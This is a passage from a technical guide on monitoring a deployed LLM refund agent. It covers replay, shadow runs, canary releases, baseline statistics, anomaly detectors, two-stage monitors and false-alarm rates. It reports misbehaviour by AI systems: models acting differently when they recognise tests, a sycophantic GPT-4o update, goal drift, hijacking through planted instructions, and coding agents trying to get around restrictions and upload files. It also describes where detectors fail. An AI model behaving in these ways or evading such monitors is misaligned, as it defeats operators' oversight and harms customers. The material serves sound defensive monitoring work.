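Replay is riskier for an agent. If the support agent replayed September's sessions with its real tools, it could look up orders that have changed since then or pay the same refunds again.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having a language model generate the tools' responses. They tested the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four kinds of help: the original session with its tool results, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no help, and in 49.5% when it had all four kinds.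 Random guessing would give 50%.

A simulation can look real and still produce the wrong rates of misaligned behaviour, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates were similar to those in the real sessions. This is encouraging, but reproducing the behaviour of a known model is easier than forecasting the behaviour of a new one.

The support agent should be simpler to simulate than a coding agent because it has only a few tools. The operator can supply the order as it stood on the day and the return policy then in force, and replace the payment tool with one that returns a confirmation without paying. Simulation is harder when the new version requests data the old one never looked up, such as the shopper's earlier orders. Unless the simulator can consult a read-only copy of the order database, it will have to invent an answer. The new version may also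 ask the shopper a question that was never answered in the old session. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating only one turn, and in preliminary trials they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more. More turns may matter for a refund that depends on several questions and answers.

### Recognisable tests and borrowed conversations

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the baseline will describe its behaviour in tests rather than in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records from several sources and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

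Recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted. In its reasoning during safety tests, the model explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. For replayed conversations, the rates on both this measure and the sorting task were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. An operator that writes its own tests can at least avoid obvious signs, such as a shopper called "Test User" or order numbers that run from 1 to 200.

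A new operator has no past traffic to replay. Williams and colleagues tried a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

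In a follow-up with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of about three on average for three recent models. But for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the work of an agent with tools. If a company that wants to use a new support agent has kept complaints its staff handled, those are probably a better starting point than public chats.

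### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives the same live requests as the current one, and the operator records the new version's decisions without carrying them out. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in clinical and research software. Unlike replay, shadow running uses current requests and data, so the new version can look up an order as it is now. The operator must pay for a second agent and make sure its tools are read-only.

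In a shadow run, the shopper sees only the current version's replies. Once the new version would have replied differently, the rest of the conversation no longer shows what would have happened if the shopper had been talking to the new version. Shadow running therefore works best for single decisions, such as whether the new version would have paid a refund, and how much, given the same conversation and order.

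*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) suggests that shadow running may be more suitable than a live trial for agents that modify records. The paper sets out a procedure for deciding when an agent may adopt a change, but does not test it on real agents. Its reason for caution is still sound, because going back to the old version restores the configuration without undoing actions outside the system. The support agent's operator can withdraw a faulty version within minutes, but will struggle to recover refunds that have already been paid.

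### Release to a small share of users

In software engineering, Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary release as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. The changed version handles a small share of real traffic, and the unchanged part of the service is the control. If a faulty version receives 5% of requests and fails on 20% of those, its failures affect only 1% of all requests.

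Suppose the support agent's new version handles 5% of sessions, or 2,500 a week, and issues out-of-policy refunds in 4% of them. That is about 100 such refunds a week, compared with ten if the old version had handled the same sessions. If the operator had released the new version to everyone, it would have issued 2,000 a week.

Google advises against comparing the new version with the old version's earlier results, because anything else that changed in the meantime will affect the difference. It is safer to run both at once and divide the sessions between them at random. If the operator gives the new version to ten companies that volunteer, the comparison will also reflect how those ten differ from the other 190.

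Short trials show little about rare faults. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) proposes sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version for 24 to 48 hours after offline tests. For the support agent, that is about 360 to 1,400 sessions and, at the usual rate, one to six bad refunds. A trial of this size can reveal a broken tool or a sharp rise in errors, but it could miss even a doubling of bad refunds. After a full week at 5%, a doubled rate would be about three standard errors above the control. A rise from 0.40% to 0.52% would take more than ten weeks to show up as clearly.

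A live trial can also make a fault look like an improvement if users like its effects. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked this behaviour. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Customer satisfaction could similarly rise during the support agent's trial because the agent was giving shoppers refunds they were not entitled to.

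Even a successful trial does not establish what normal use looks like. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that no recorded trace fully matches live traffic, and that new tools and user behaviour keep changing that traffic. The operator should treat pre-release figures as a forecast and check them against the first weeks of full use.

### How many sessions a baseline needs

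When a test finds no faults, the operator still has to ask how common they could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no fault in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about

p = 3 / n.

Sheahan and Carroll apply the same calculation to their 100,000 conversations, in which a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

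If the support agent passes all 200 tasks in a test suite, its rate of bad refunds could still be as high as 1.5%, or 750 a week, even if the tasks perfectly represented real use. An agent with the usual rate of 0.40% would pass all 200 about 45% of the time. Williams and colleagues point out that even a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. For example, the support agent's operator could replay every past session with a refund above $500 and one in ten of the others, then give each replayed session from the second group ten times the weight.

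For a fault that already occurs at a measurable rate, the operator needs a baseline precise enough to show a change. Let p₀ be the baseline rate from n₀ sessions and p₁ the rate in n₁ later sessions. If nothing has changed, the standard error of the difference is about

SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)].

Suppose the rate of bad refunds was 0.40% in the baseline and is 0.52% in one week of 50,000 sessions, which means 260 bad refunds instead of 200. How convincing this is depends on the size of the baseline:

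| Sessions in the baseline | Bad refunds in the baseline | Standard error of the difference | Size of the rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 | 0.053 points | 2.3 |
| 50,000 | 200 | 0.040 points | 3.0 |
| 200,000 | 800 | 0.032 points | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | – | 0.028 points | 4.3 |

Chance alone would produce a rise of 2.3 standard errors in about one comparison in 90, and a rise of 3.8 in about one in 14,000. Increasing the baseline from 20,000 to 200,000 sessions therefore makes a real rise much easier to distinguish from chance. A still larger baseline would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the week being compared. The support agent handles 20,000 sessions in less than three days and 200,000 in four weeks.

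A small baseline is also a problem because any chance error in a fixed baseline affects every comparison, whereas chance errors in the weekly figures vary from week to week. With 20,000 sessions, the operator could easily measure 0.355% when the true rate is 0.40%. Each normal week would then look too high by about one and a half times its own standard error until somebody measured the baseline again.

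These calculations assume that the true rate is the same every week. Williams and colleagues found that rates can vary considerably between weeks, which a larger sample from a single week will not show. Suppose the support agent's true rate typically varies by 15% from week to week, or 30 bad refunds. Combined with the chance variation of about 14, this gives a typical variation of about 33 (the square root of 30² + 14²). An extra 60 bad refunds is then less than twice the typical variation, however many sessions the baseline contains. It is therefore better to collect the 200,000 sessions over several weeks and record each week's rate separately, so that the operator knows how much the rate varies as well as its average.

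### Repeated runs of the same task

The variation between identical runs also affects whether an agent succeeds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, using three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, and collected 60,000 traces. With everything held constant, an agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, did not help. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the problem.

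*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation, based on identical runs, that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one, since halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Agents that work with business software can vary even more on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

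An average over many tasks hides this inconsistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ, called pass@k, and every time with probability ρᵏ, called pass^k. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

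Inconsistency also affects tasks that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built each group from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and none of the questions required tools or several steps. The results are still a good reason for an operator to test more than one wording of a request. For example, the support agent may correctly refuse a late return when the shopper asks politely but grant it when the same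 shopper mentions a birthday.

Repeated runs are no substitute for more tasks. For M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate as

Var = v / M + q / (N × M),

where v measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and q is the average chance variation within a task. More runs reduce only the part with q. In their numerical example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct figure is 7.3.

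The effect is just as strong for a rare fault. Suppose the support agent's bad refunds all come from 4% of tasks, and it fails each of those tasks one time in ten, which gives the usual 0.40% overall. Running 200 tasks 100 times each produces 20,000 sessions. But the 200 tasks might include four of the fault-prone ones, or twelve, and repeating the same tasks can't correct that. The 20,000 sessions estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 1,900 sessions that each use a different task.

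Repeated runs are still useful for finding unreliable tasks. As *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes, a prompt that produces no failures in a few runs may still fail sometimes. If an agent fails a task one time in ten, five runs will show no failures 59% of the time. A reasonable plan is to run a large sample of different sessions once each, then repeat the ones where a mistake would be serious.

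### Separate baselines for different tasks

An overall success rate combines results from easy and hard tasks. In the tests by Milletarì and Kundu, further training raised the model's success rate by 14.5 points in banking support but by only 3.9 in retail. Within banking support, the success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28, though about half of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. An operator that looked only at the average would not know which customers had benefited.

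Separate rates also let the operator recognise a mix shift. Suppose 40,000 of the support agent's weekly sessions are simple, with bad refunds in 0.10% of them, and 10,000 are disputed returns, with bad refunds in 1.60%. That makes 40 + 160 = 200 bad refunds a week. If disputed returns rise to 15,000 a week in January and simple sessions fall to 35,000, the operator should expect 35 + 240 = 275, even though the agent has not changed. The operator can then compare January's weekly totals with 275 instead of 200.

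Dividing sessions into more types leaves fewer of each. A baseline of 20,000 sessions would contain only 16 bad refunds from simple sessions, give or take about four by chance, so that rate is uncertain by a quarter. Two to five broad types will usually be enough. The operator can also replay extra sessions of a rare type, as long as it weights each type by its real share when calculating the overall rate. Dividing by company as well would leave most of the 200 companies with hardly any bad refunds, and a company that has just joined has no history. Individual customers therefore need other methods.

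### What to freeze

A later comparison is only valid if the operator measures in the same way. Even switching to a better judge can distort the comparison. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), more capable judges found more of the misbehaviour in test conversations with known faults. If the support agent's old judge finds 80% of bad refunds and a new one finds 95%, the number correctly flagged will rise from 160 to 190 a week even though the agent has not changed. When OpenAI changed its judges, it recalculated GPT-5's results on the hard prompts so that they could be compared with later models' results.

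Operators should also decide what would count as a problem before they see the results. Lonkar proposes setting the largest decline the operator will tolerate in each ability that an update must not damage, then requiring evidence that the real decline is smaller. This is stricter than checking that there is no significant difference, because a small trial will usually find none. Suppose the support agent's operator will accept a bad-refund rate of up to 0.50%. A replay of 20,000 sessions with 80 bad refunds passes, because the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 0.48%. A week's trial with 10 bad refunds in 2,500 sessions has the same 0.40% rate but fails, because its upper limit is about 0.68%. Lonkar also warns that developers who use the results to improve the new version need fresh sessions to test the improved one.

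Copying errors can also matter. In the registered analysis for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made their method look better than it was. They found the mistake during their analysis and corrected it in the paper.

Before release, the support agent's operator should save a dated copy of the following:

- The agent: the exact model version, instructions, tool definitions, permissions and rules for human approval.
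- The return policies of all 200 companies, as they stood during the measurement.
- The sample: the dates, how the operator chose the sessions, which ones it left out, and the share of each task type.
- The judge: its model version, settings and full instructions, with its measured sensitivity and specificity.
- The criteria: a written definition of an out-of-policy refund, with decisions on borderline cases such as goodwill payments.
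- The results: the number of sessions and bad refunds for each task type and each week, as well as the rates.
- The thresholds: the largest rise the operator will tolerate, the number of standard errors that triggers an alert, and the window for each comparison.

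## Checking individual interactions

Once the operator has saved a baseline, it can compare live sessions with it. A single absurd refund of $50,000 is hard to spot in weekly totals, because it adds only one to a count of 200 refunds. To find it, the operator has to check the session itself, and if it checks early enough it can stop the payment. But almost all sessions are fine, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms.

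### Steps, sequences and totals

A monitor can compare a single step with similar steps in the baseline. If 99.9% of the support agent's past refunds were below $400, a $900 refund stands out, although it may be correct for an expensive coat. These comparisons take little compute and show a reviewer exactly which tool call to check.

A sequence can also be wrong even when each step is normal. The support agent should look up the order and read the return policy before it pays, so a payment without an earlier policy lookup should trigger an alert. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor built from rules of this kind, based on European data-protection law. The paper's main example is a shopping agent that can issue refunds and send marketing emails. One rule blocks any use of personal data for marketing unless the shopper consented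 to it earlier in the trace. Only the shop's opt-in mechanism can record consent, so a message from the shopper saying they agreed yesterday does not satisfy the rule.

The rules are exact, but they depend on a program that labels the personal data in each message. With perfect labels, none of the test attacks succeeded. When the researchers added errors to the labels at a rate of 10%, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false-alarm rate rose to as much as 16%.

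Where no strict rule applies, the operator can measure how unusual a sequence is. For a session with tool calls c₁ to cₖ, a simple score is

S = (1/k) × Σ −log₂ P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁),

where P(cᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) is how often, in the baseline, the agent called tool cᵢ directly after tool cᵢ₋₁. Suppose the support agent reads the policy after 95% of order lookups and pays immediately after 0.5%. The usual step adds 0.07 to the sum and the rare one adds 7.6. Dividing by k makes long and short sessions comparable, but it also dilutes one strange step in a long session, so the operator should keep the largest single value as well. It also has to give pairs of tools that never occurred in the baseline a small probability, since a probability of zero would make the score infinite.

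More complex detectors learn whole templates of normal behaviour. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis does well in its own tests but needs labelled templates for each scenario. Another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless traces.

Session totals, such as tool calls, tokens, records opened and money paid, can reveal loops and bulk copying. The operator should compare them within a task type, because a disputed return normally takes more steps than a simple one. The operator should also limit how many totals it checks. If it checks 20 unrelated totals, and a normal session has a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding each limit, it will flag 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of normal sessions, which is about 1,000 false alarms a week for the support agent.

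### Drift within a long session

Suppose a shopper asks the support agent to refund one pair of shoes. The agent looks up the order, then the shopper's other orders, then the saved addresses to confirm the shopper's identity, and finally corrects an address that looks out of date. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, but the shopper never asked the agent to change an address. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift from the goal is hard to detect in real time because it builds up gradually, while a check at the end may find it only after the agent has done a lot of unwanted work.

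One cause is that when an agent's session becomes too long for the model, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how this can silently remove safety constraints, because a summary that keeps what the task needs may leave out a constraint that has not come up again. For example, an instruction never to send a refund to a different card could disappear.

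Agents can also inherit drift from one another. In a stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit when pressured to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way. Sessions where one agent hands a case to another therefore need particular attention.

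*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether measures of single steps can detect drift. In the test sessions, every step used legitimate tools, but the session as a whole departed from the user's task. The researchers tried nine measures, such as how uncertain a model was about a step, with three models. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The best combination reached 73%. They then had models score the same sessions on whether the agent stayed within its role, still pursued the user's goal, and had evidence for what it did. These scores reached an AUC of 97% to 99%.

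That test used completed sessions. To detect drift as it happens, He and colleagues built a monitor that checks each step. A model first lists the task's requirements and the evidence that would show each one is met. After every step, a model fills in a form that records, for example, whether the step fits the agent's role and whether it meets a requirement. Fixed formulas turn the forms into scores for role, goal and evidence and accumulate them over the session, so a reviewer can later recalculate the scores that led to an alert. The monitor needs about one model call per step.

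The monitor's F1 score was above 93% in all three domains with the two larger models the researchers tested. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of bad cases found, so it depends on how common drift is in the test. Real drift may also be less distinct than the drift in these sessions, which the researchers constructed. Detection was harder when nothing outside the agent showed whether the task was complete. It is easier for the support agent, because a payment confirmation marks the point after which most further activity needs a reason.

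### A cheap pass over everything, then a judge

Having a model read every step of 50,000 sessions is expensive. Many monitors therefore use two stages, with a cheap check of all traffic and a model judge for whatever the check flags. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which is in private preview for agents on Google's own platform, adds a closer look at single tool calls. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a process with these steps:

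1. The agent's software records logs and traces through OpenTelemetry, including the text of prompts and responses.
2. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the records for outliers.
3. A language model reads each flagged session, decides whether it is a threat and explains its verdict.
4. A further analysis can examine individual tool calls, including their parameters.
5. The system sends its findings to Google's security console.

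Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. These calls cause no errors and break no explicit policy, but the statistical pass flags the session because they are numerous and repetitive. The language model then analyses the exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue. It reports resource exhaustion with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting the user's access to the tool.

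The example shows how the stages divide the work, but Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The system requires operators to record the content of conversations, which OpenTelemetry does not do by default. The system's built-in detectors cover security and operational risks, such as misuse of tools and endless loops. Google is still developing a way for customers to add rules about their own business.

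In a two-stage monitor, the judge reads only the sessions that the lightweight first stage flags. A refund on day 45 under a 30-day policy involves the same calls, in the same order, as a proper refund, so a first stage that relies only on statistics will miss it. For the support agent, the first stage should therefore check policy rules as well as statistics, and the operator should also send the judge a random sample of sessions. A sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about four bad refunds, enough to show over a few weeks whether the first stage is missing an entire kind of fault.

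Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor whose first stage used rules to choose which actions a language model should examine before the agent carried them out. Compared with examining every action, this used 69% fewer tokens, but the share of harmful runs detected fell from 81.5% to 72.8%. The share of safe runs wrongly flagged also fell, from 11.8% to 5.9%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mainly on how rare harmful runs are.

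### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the support agent handles 50,000 sessions a week, and in five of them somebody hijacks it by planting instructions in text it reads, such as an attachment to a complaint. A monitor that detects 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will flag about five hijacked sessions (5 × 0.95 = 4.75) and 500 normal ones (49,995 × 0.01), so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 42 hours a week.

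In general, if π is the share of bad sessions, Se the monitor's sensitivity and F its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π) × F).

The monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99% if it detected all five hijacked sessions. For half the alerts to be real, the operator would need to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000.

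Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in 1999. His example was a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the system detected every one of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

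Axelsson expected a human operator to learn to ignore such a system. The journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* cites studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, so the exact level was uncertain.

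A second stage helps because the false-alarm rates multiply. Suppose a first pass that takes little compute flags 90% of the support agent's hijacked sessions and 3% of normal ones, so a judge reads about 1,500 sessions instead of 50,000. The judge then confirms 90% of the hijacked sessions it receives and 5% of the normal ones. Together, the two stages detect 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of hijacked sessions, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15%. This produces about four real alerts and 75 false ones, so about one alert in 20 is real, and a reviewer can read them all in a day.

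The calculation requires the judge's error rates on the sessions that the first pass sends it. The normal sessions in this group are the strangest ones, so the judge will probably make more mistakes on them than on a random sample. An operator that measured the judge on ordinary sessions would underestimate the number of false alarms.

### Detectors outside their own tests

Published results for agent monitors often don't show this problem, because the tests contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

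The researchers then tested several detectors themselves. They trained most of them on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces from five areas, including banking and email. They set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, then calculated what its precision would be if 2% of sessions were attacks. To see whether the detectors would work beyond AgentDrift, they applied them to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models.

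They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needs no training on either set. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has the model judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The precision reported below for AlignmentCheck follows from its own rule of flagging a session if any step looks suspicious.

| Detector | AUC on AgentDrift | Precision on AgentDrift with 2% attacks | AUC on AgentDojo |
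|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model of tools and behaviour | 88% | 7.6% | 47% |
| Neural network that reads the order of tool calls | 94% | 23.8% | 51% |
| Model of word frequencies | 99.9% | 100% | 52% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 7.3% | 93% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 5.4% | 93% |

The simple model had an AUC of 88% but raised 12.2 false alerts for every real one. Its precision depended heavily on which harmless sessions were in the test. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. Overall, it flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. At the support agent's rate of five hijacked sessions in 50,000, it would raise about 9,600 false alerts and four real ones a week.

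Detection got only slightly worse on new tasks when the tools stayed the same, but much worse with new tools. When the researchers hid all the tool names, the neural network's AUC fell from 94% to 67% and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The network had a special input for unknown tools, but it had never learned to use it because every tool in the training data was known. Once about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, detectors that relied on tool names lost their advantage over one that used only features such as session length. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the network's false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%. An operator that gives its agent a new tool, for example to issue store credit, should retest the monitor before relying on its alerts.

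None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. They had partly learned patterns left by the way AgentDrift's data was generated. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training traces but under 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo also has such patterns, with five fixed strings appearing in 99.6% of the compromised traces and in no benign ones. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on either benchmark while learning little about hijacked agents.

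AlignmentCheck ranked sessions well on AgentDojo, probably because it compares actions with the request instead of looking for familiar words. However, its developer, Meta, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so the result may be too favourable. Despite the good ranking, most of its alerts were false when 2% of AgentDojo sessions were attacks, with a precision of 9.6% using Llama and 32% using Claude. The study's limits include a sample of only 392 benign AgentDojo traces and no attackers who adapt to the detector, but it is still good evidence that operators should measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on their own traffic.

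### Unusual does not mean harmful

Sommer and Paxson raised a more basic objection to anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper about attacks on computer networks. They argue that machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and then has to recognise attacks unlike anything in its training. It can flag unusual activity, but somebody still has to work out whether the difference matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. Errors also do more harm than in many other uses of machine learning, such as recommending books, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

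Snowflake, a company that sells data software, found how wide the gap can be when it tested a detector on its own employees' agent sessions. The detector looked mainly for people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity, and Snowflake says it was not designed as a general check for misaligned agents. Reviewers read 610 sessions that it had flagged:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
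|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Most of the flagged sessions contained legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. The model's confidence poorly predicted which sessions were harmful. Snowflake does not present these figures as the accuracy of a finished product. It also does not say how many sessions the detector examined or how many harmful ones it missed, so the figures give the precision of one set of alerts but not the false-alarm rate or detection rate.

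Agent interactions include a written statement of what the user wanted, which network traffic usually lacks. A language model can compare each action with that request. The results of He and colleagues and the transfer of AlignmentCheck to a new benchmark suggest that this narrows the gap considerably. Snowflake's detector mainly targeted misuse by people, but its confirmed cases included some in which the agent had apparently exceeded the user's request.

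However, the request often doesn't show whether an action was allowed. If the support agent refunds a $900 coat after 45 days, the judge needs a record of whether the shop's manager approved an exception, which may exist only in an email. Snowflake now plans to give its detector information about ownership, authorisation, the scope of the request and the effects of each action before it escalates a case. Better context won't remove the base-rate problem. AlignmentCheck's best result in the hijacking study, with Claude on AgentDojo, had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, which would still mean about 1,900 false alerts a week for the support agent.

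### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A monitor that blocks actions can prevent harm, but every check takes time and every false alarm interrupts a legitimate customer. Google's system avoids the delay by analysing sessions outside the live process. The first suspicious call may therefore have run before the finding arrives, though an application can use the finding to block later calls. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes a trained model that checks each step after the agent has taken it and, if it finds a problem, stops the session before the next step. This limits the damage but does not undo the first bad step, which for the support agent may be the payment.

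Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses blocking. It originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default on several plans. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier examines each tool call and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. InfoQ (2026) describes this as another two-stage system, with a fast filter for most calls and deeper analysis for uncertain ones.

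BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. False alarms add up over a session. If the support agent makes ten tool calls per session and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, it will interrupt 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or 3.9%, of sessions, which is nearly 2,000 a week. If it checks only payments, and a fifth of sessions include one, it will wrongly stop about 40 a week.

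OpenAI chose review for its internal coding agents. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was checking 99.9% of their traffic, with access to the full conversation, the tool calls and the agent's reasoning. The reviews found agents trying to get around restrictions and to upload files to the public internet. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes, which is quick for an investigation but too slow to stop an upload.

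The choice depends on how much harm an action can do and how likely an alert is to be right. Let p be the probability that a flagged refund is bad, L the loss that blocking it would prevent, and c the cost of wrongly stopping a good one. Blocking is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (L + c).

If a wrongful block costs $10 in staff time and goodwill, blocking a $40 refund makes sense only if p exceeds 20%, while for a $5,000 refund p need only exceed 0.2%. With the single monitor above, where about 1% of alerts are real, blocking makes sense only for refunds above about $1,000. The two-stage monitor, where about 5% are real, lowers that threshold to about $190.

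The operator of a refund agent can often have a judge read the whole session before the payment goes out, without delaying the conversation. Shoppers are used to waiting several days for a refund to reach their card, so the agent can confirm the request immediately and hold the payment in a queue for an hour while the judge reviews the session. This does not work for actions that take effect at once, such as showing someone a stranger's address. For those, the operator needs a fast rule that runs before the tool call, even if the rule is cruder than a judge.

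### Faults that leave each session looking normal

Even a perfect check of each session would not reveal every fault. If a new model version makes bad refunds slightly more common, a judge can label every bad refund correctly, but the operator will only see the increase by tracking the count over time.

Harm can also be spread over many sessions. A shopper may report a damaged parcel every week and get a $30 refund each time, as the policy allows. An honest shopper could have had any one of these sessions, so the operator can see the pattern only by looking at related sessions together.

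## Comparing each customer with its own past and with its peers

The operator can group related sessions by company or by shopper. Grouping by company shows whether the support agent serves each of its 200 companies properly, while grouping by shopper can reveal someone who reports a damaged parcel every week. The statistics are much the same, but an alert about a company leads to a check of its settings, whereas an alert about a shopper may lead the operator to refuse an honest person a refund.

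### Why one agent behaves differently for different customers

All 200 companies use the same model, but each supplies its own instructions, tools and data and has different shoppers. One company may tell the support agent to be generous to regular customers, and another to apply the policy strictly. A third may have order records without delivery dates, so the agent has to rely on the dates shoppers give. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), a paper about a standard for connecting agents to outside systems, explains that nobody can determine beforehand exactly which tools an agent will call, because this depends on the task and on the data it finds along the way.

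Some faults affect only one company. Suppose a company edits its instructions and accidentally deletes the line that limits returns to 30 days. Its bad refunds rise tenfold, but the deployment's total hardly changes. Its sessions also look normal next to those of other companies, because some of those companies do accept late returns.

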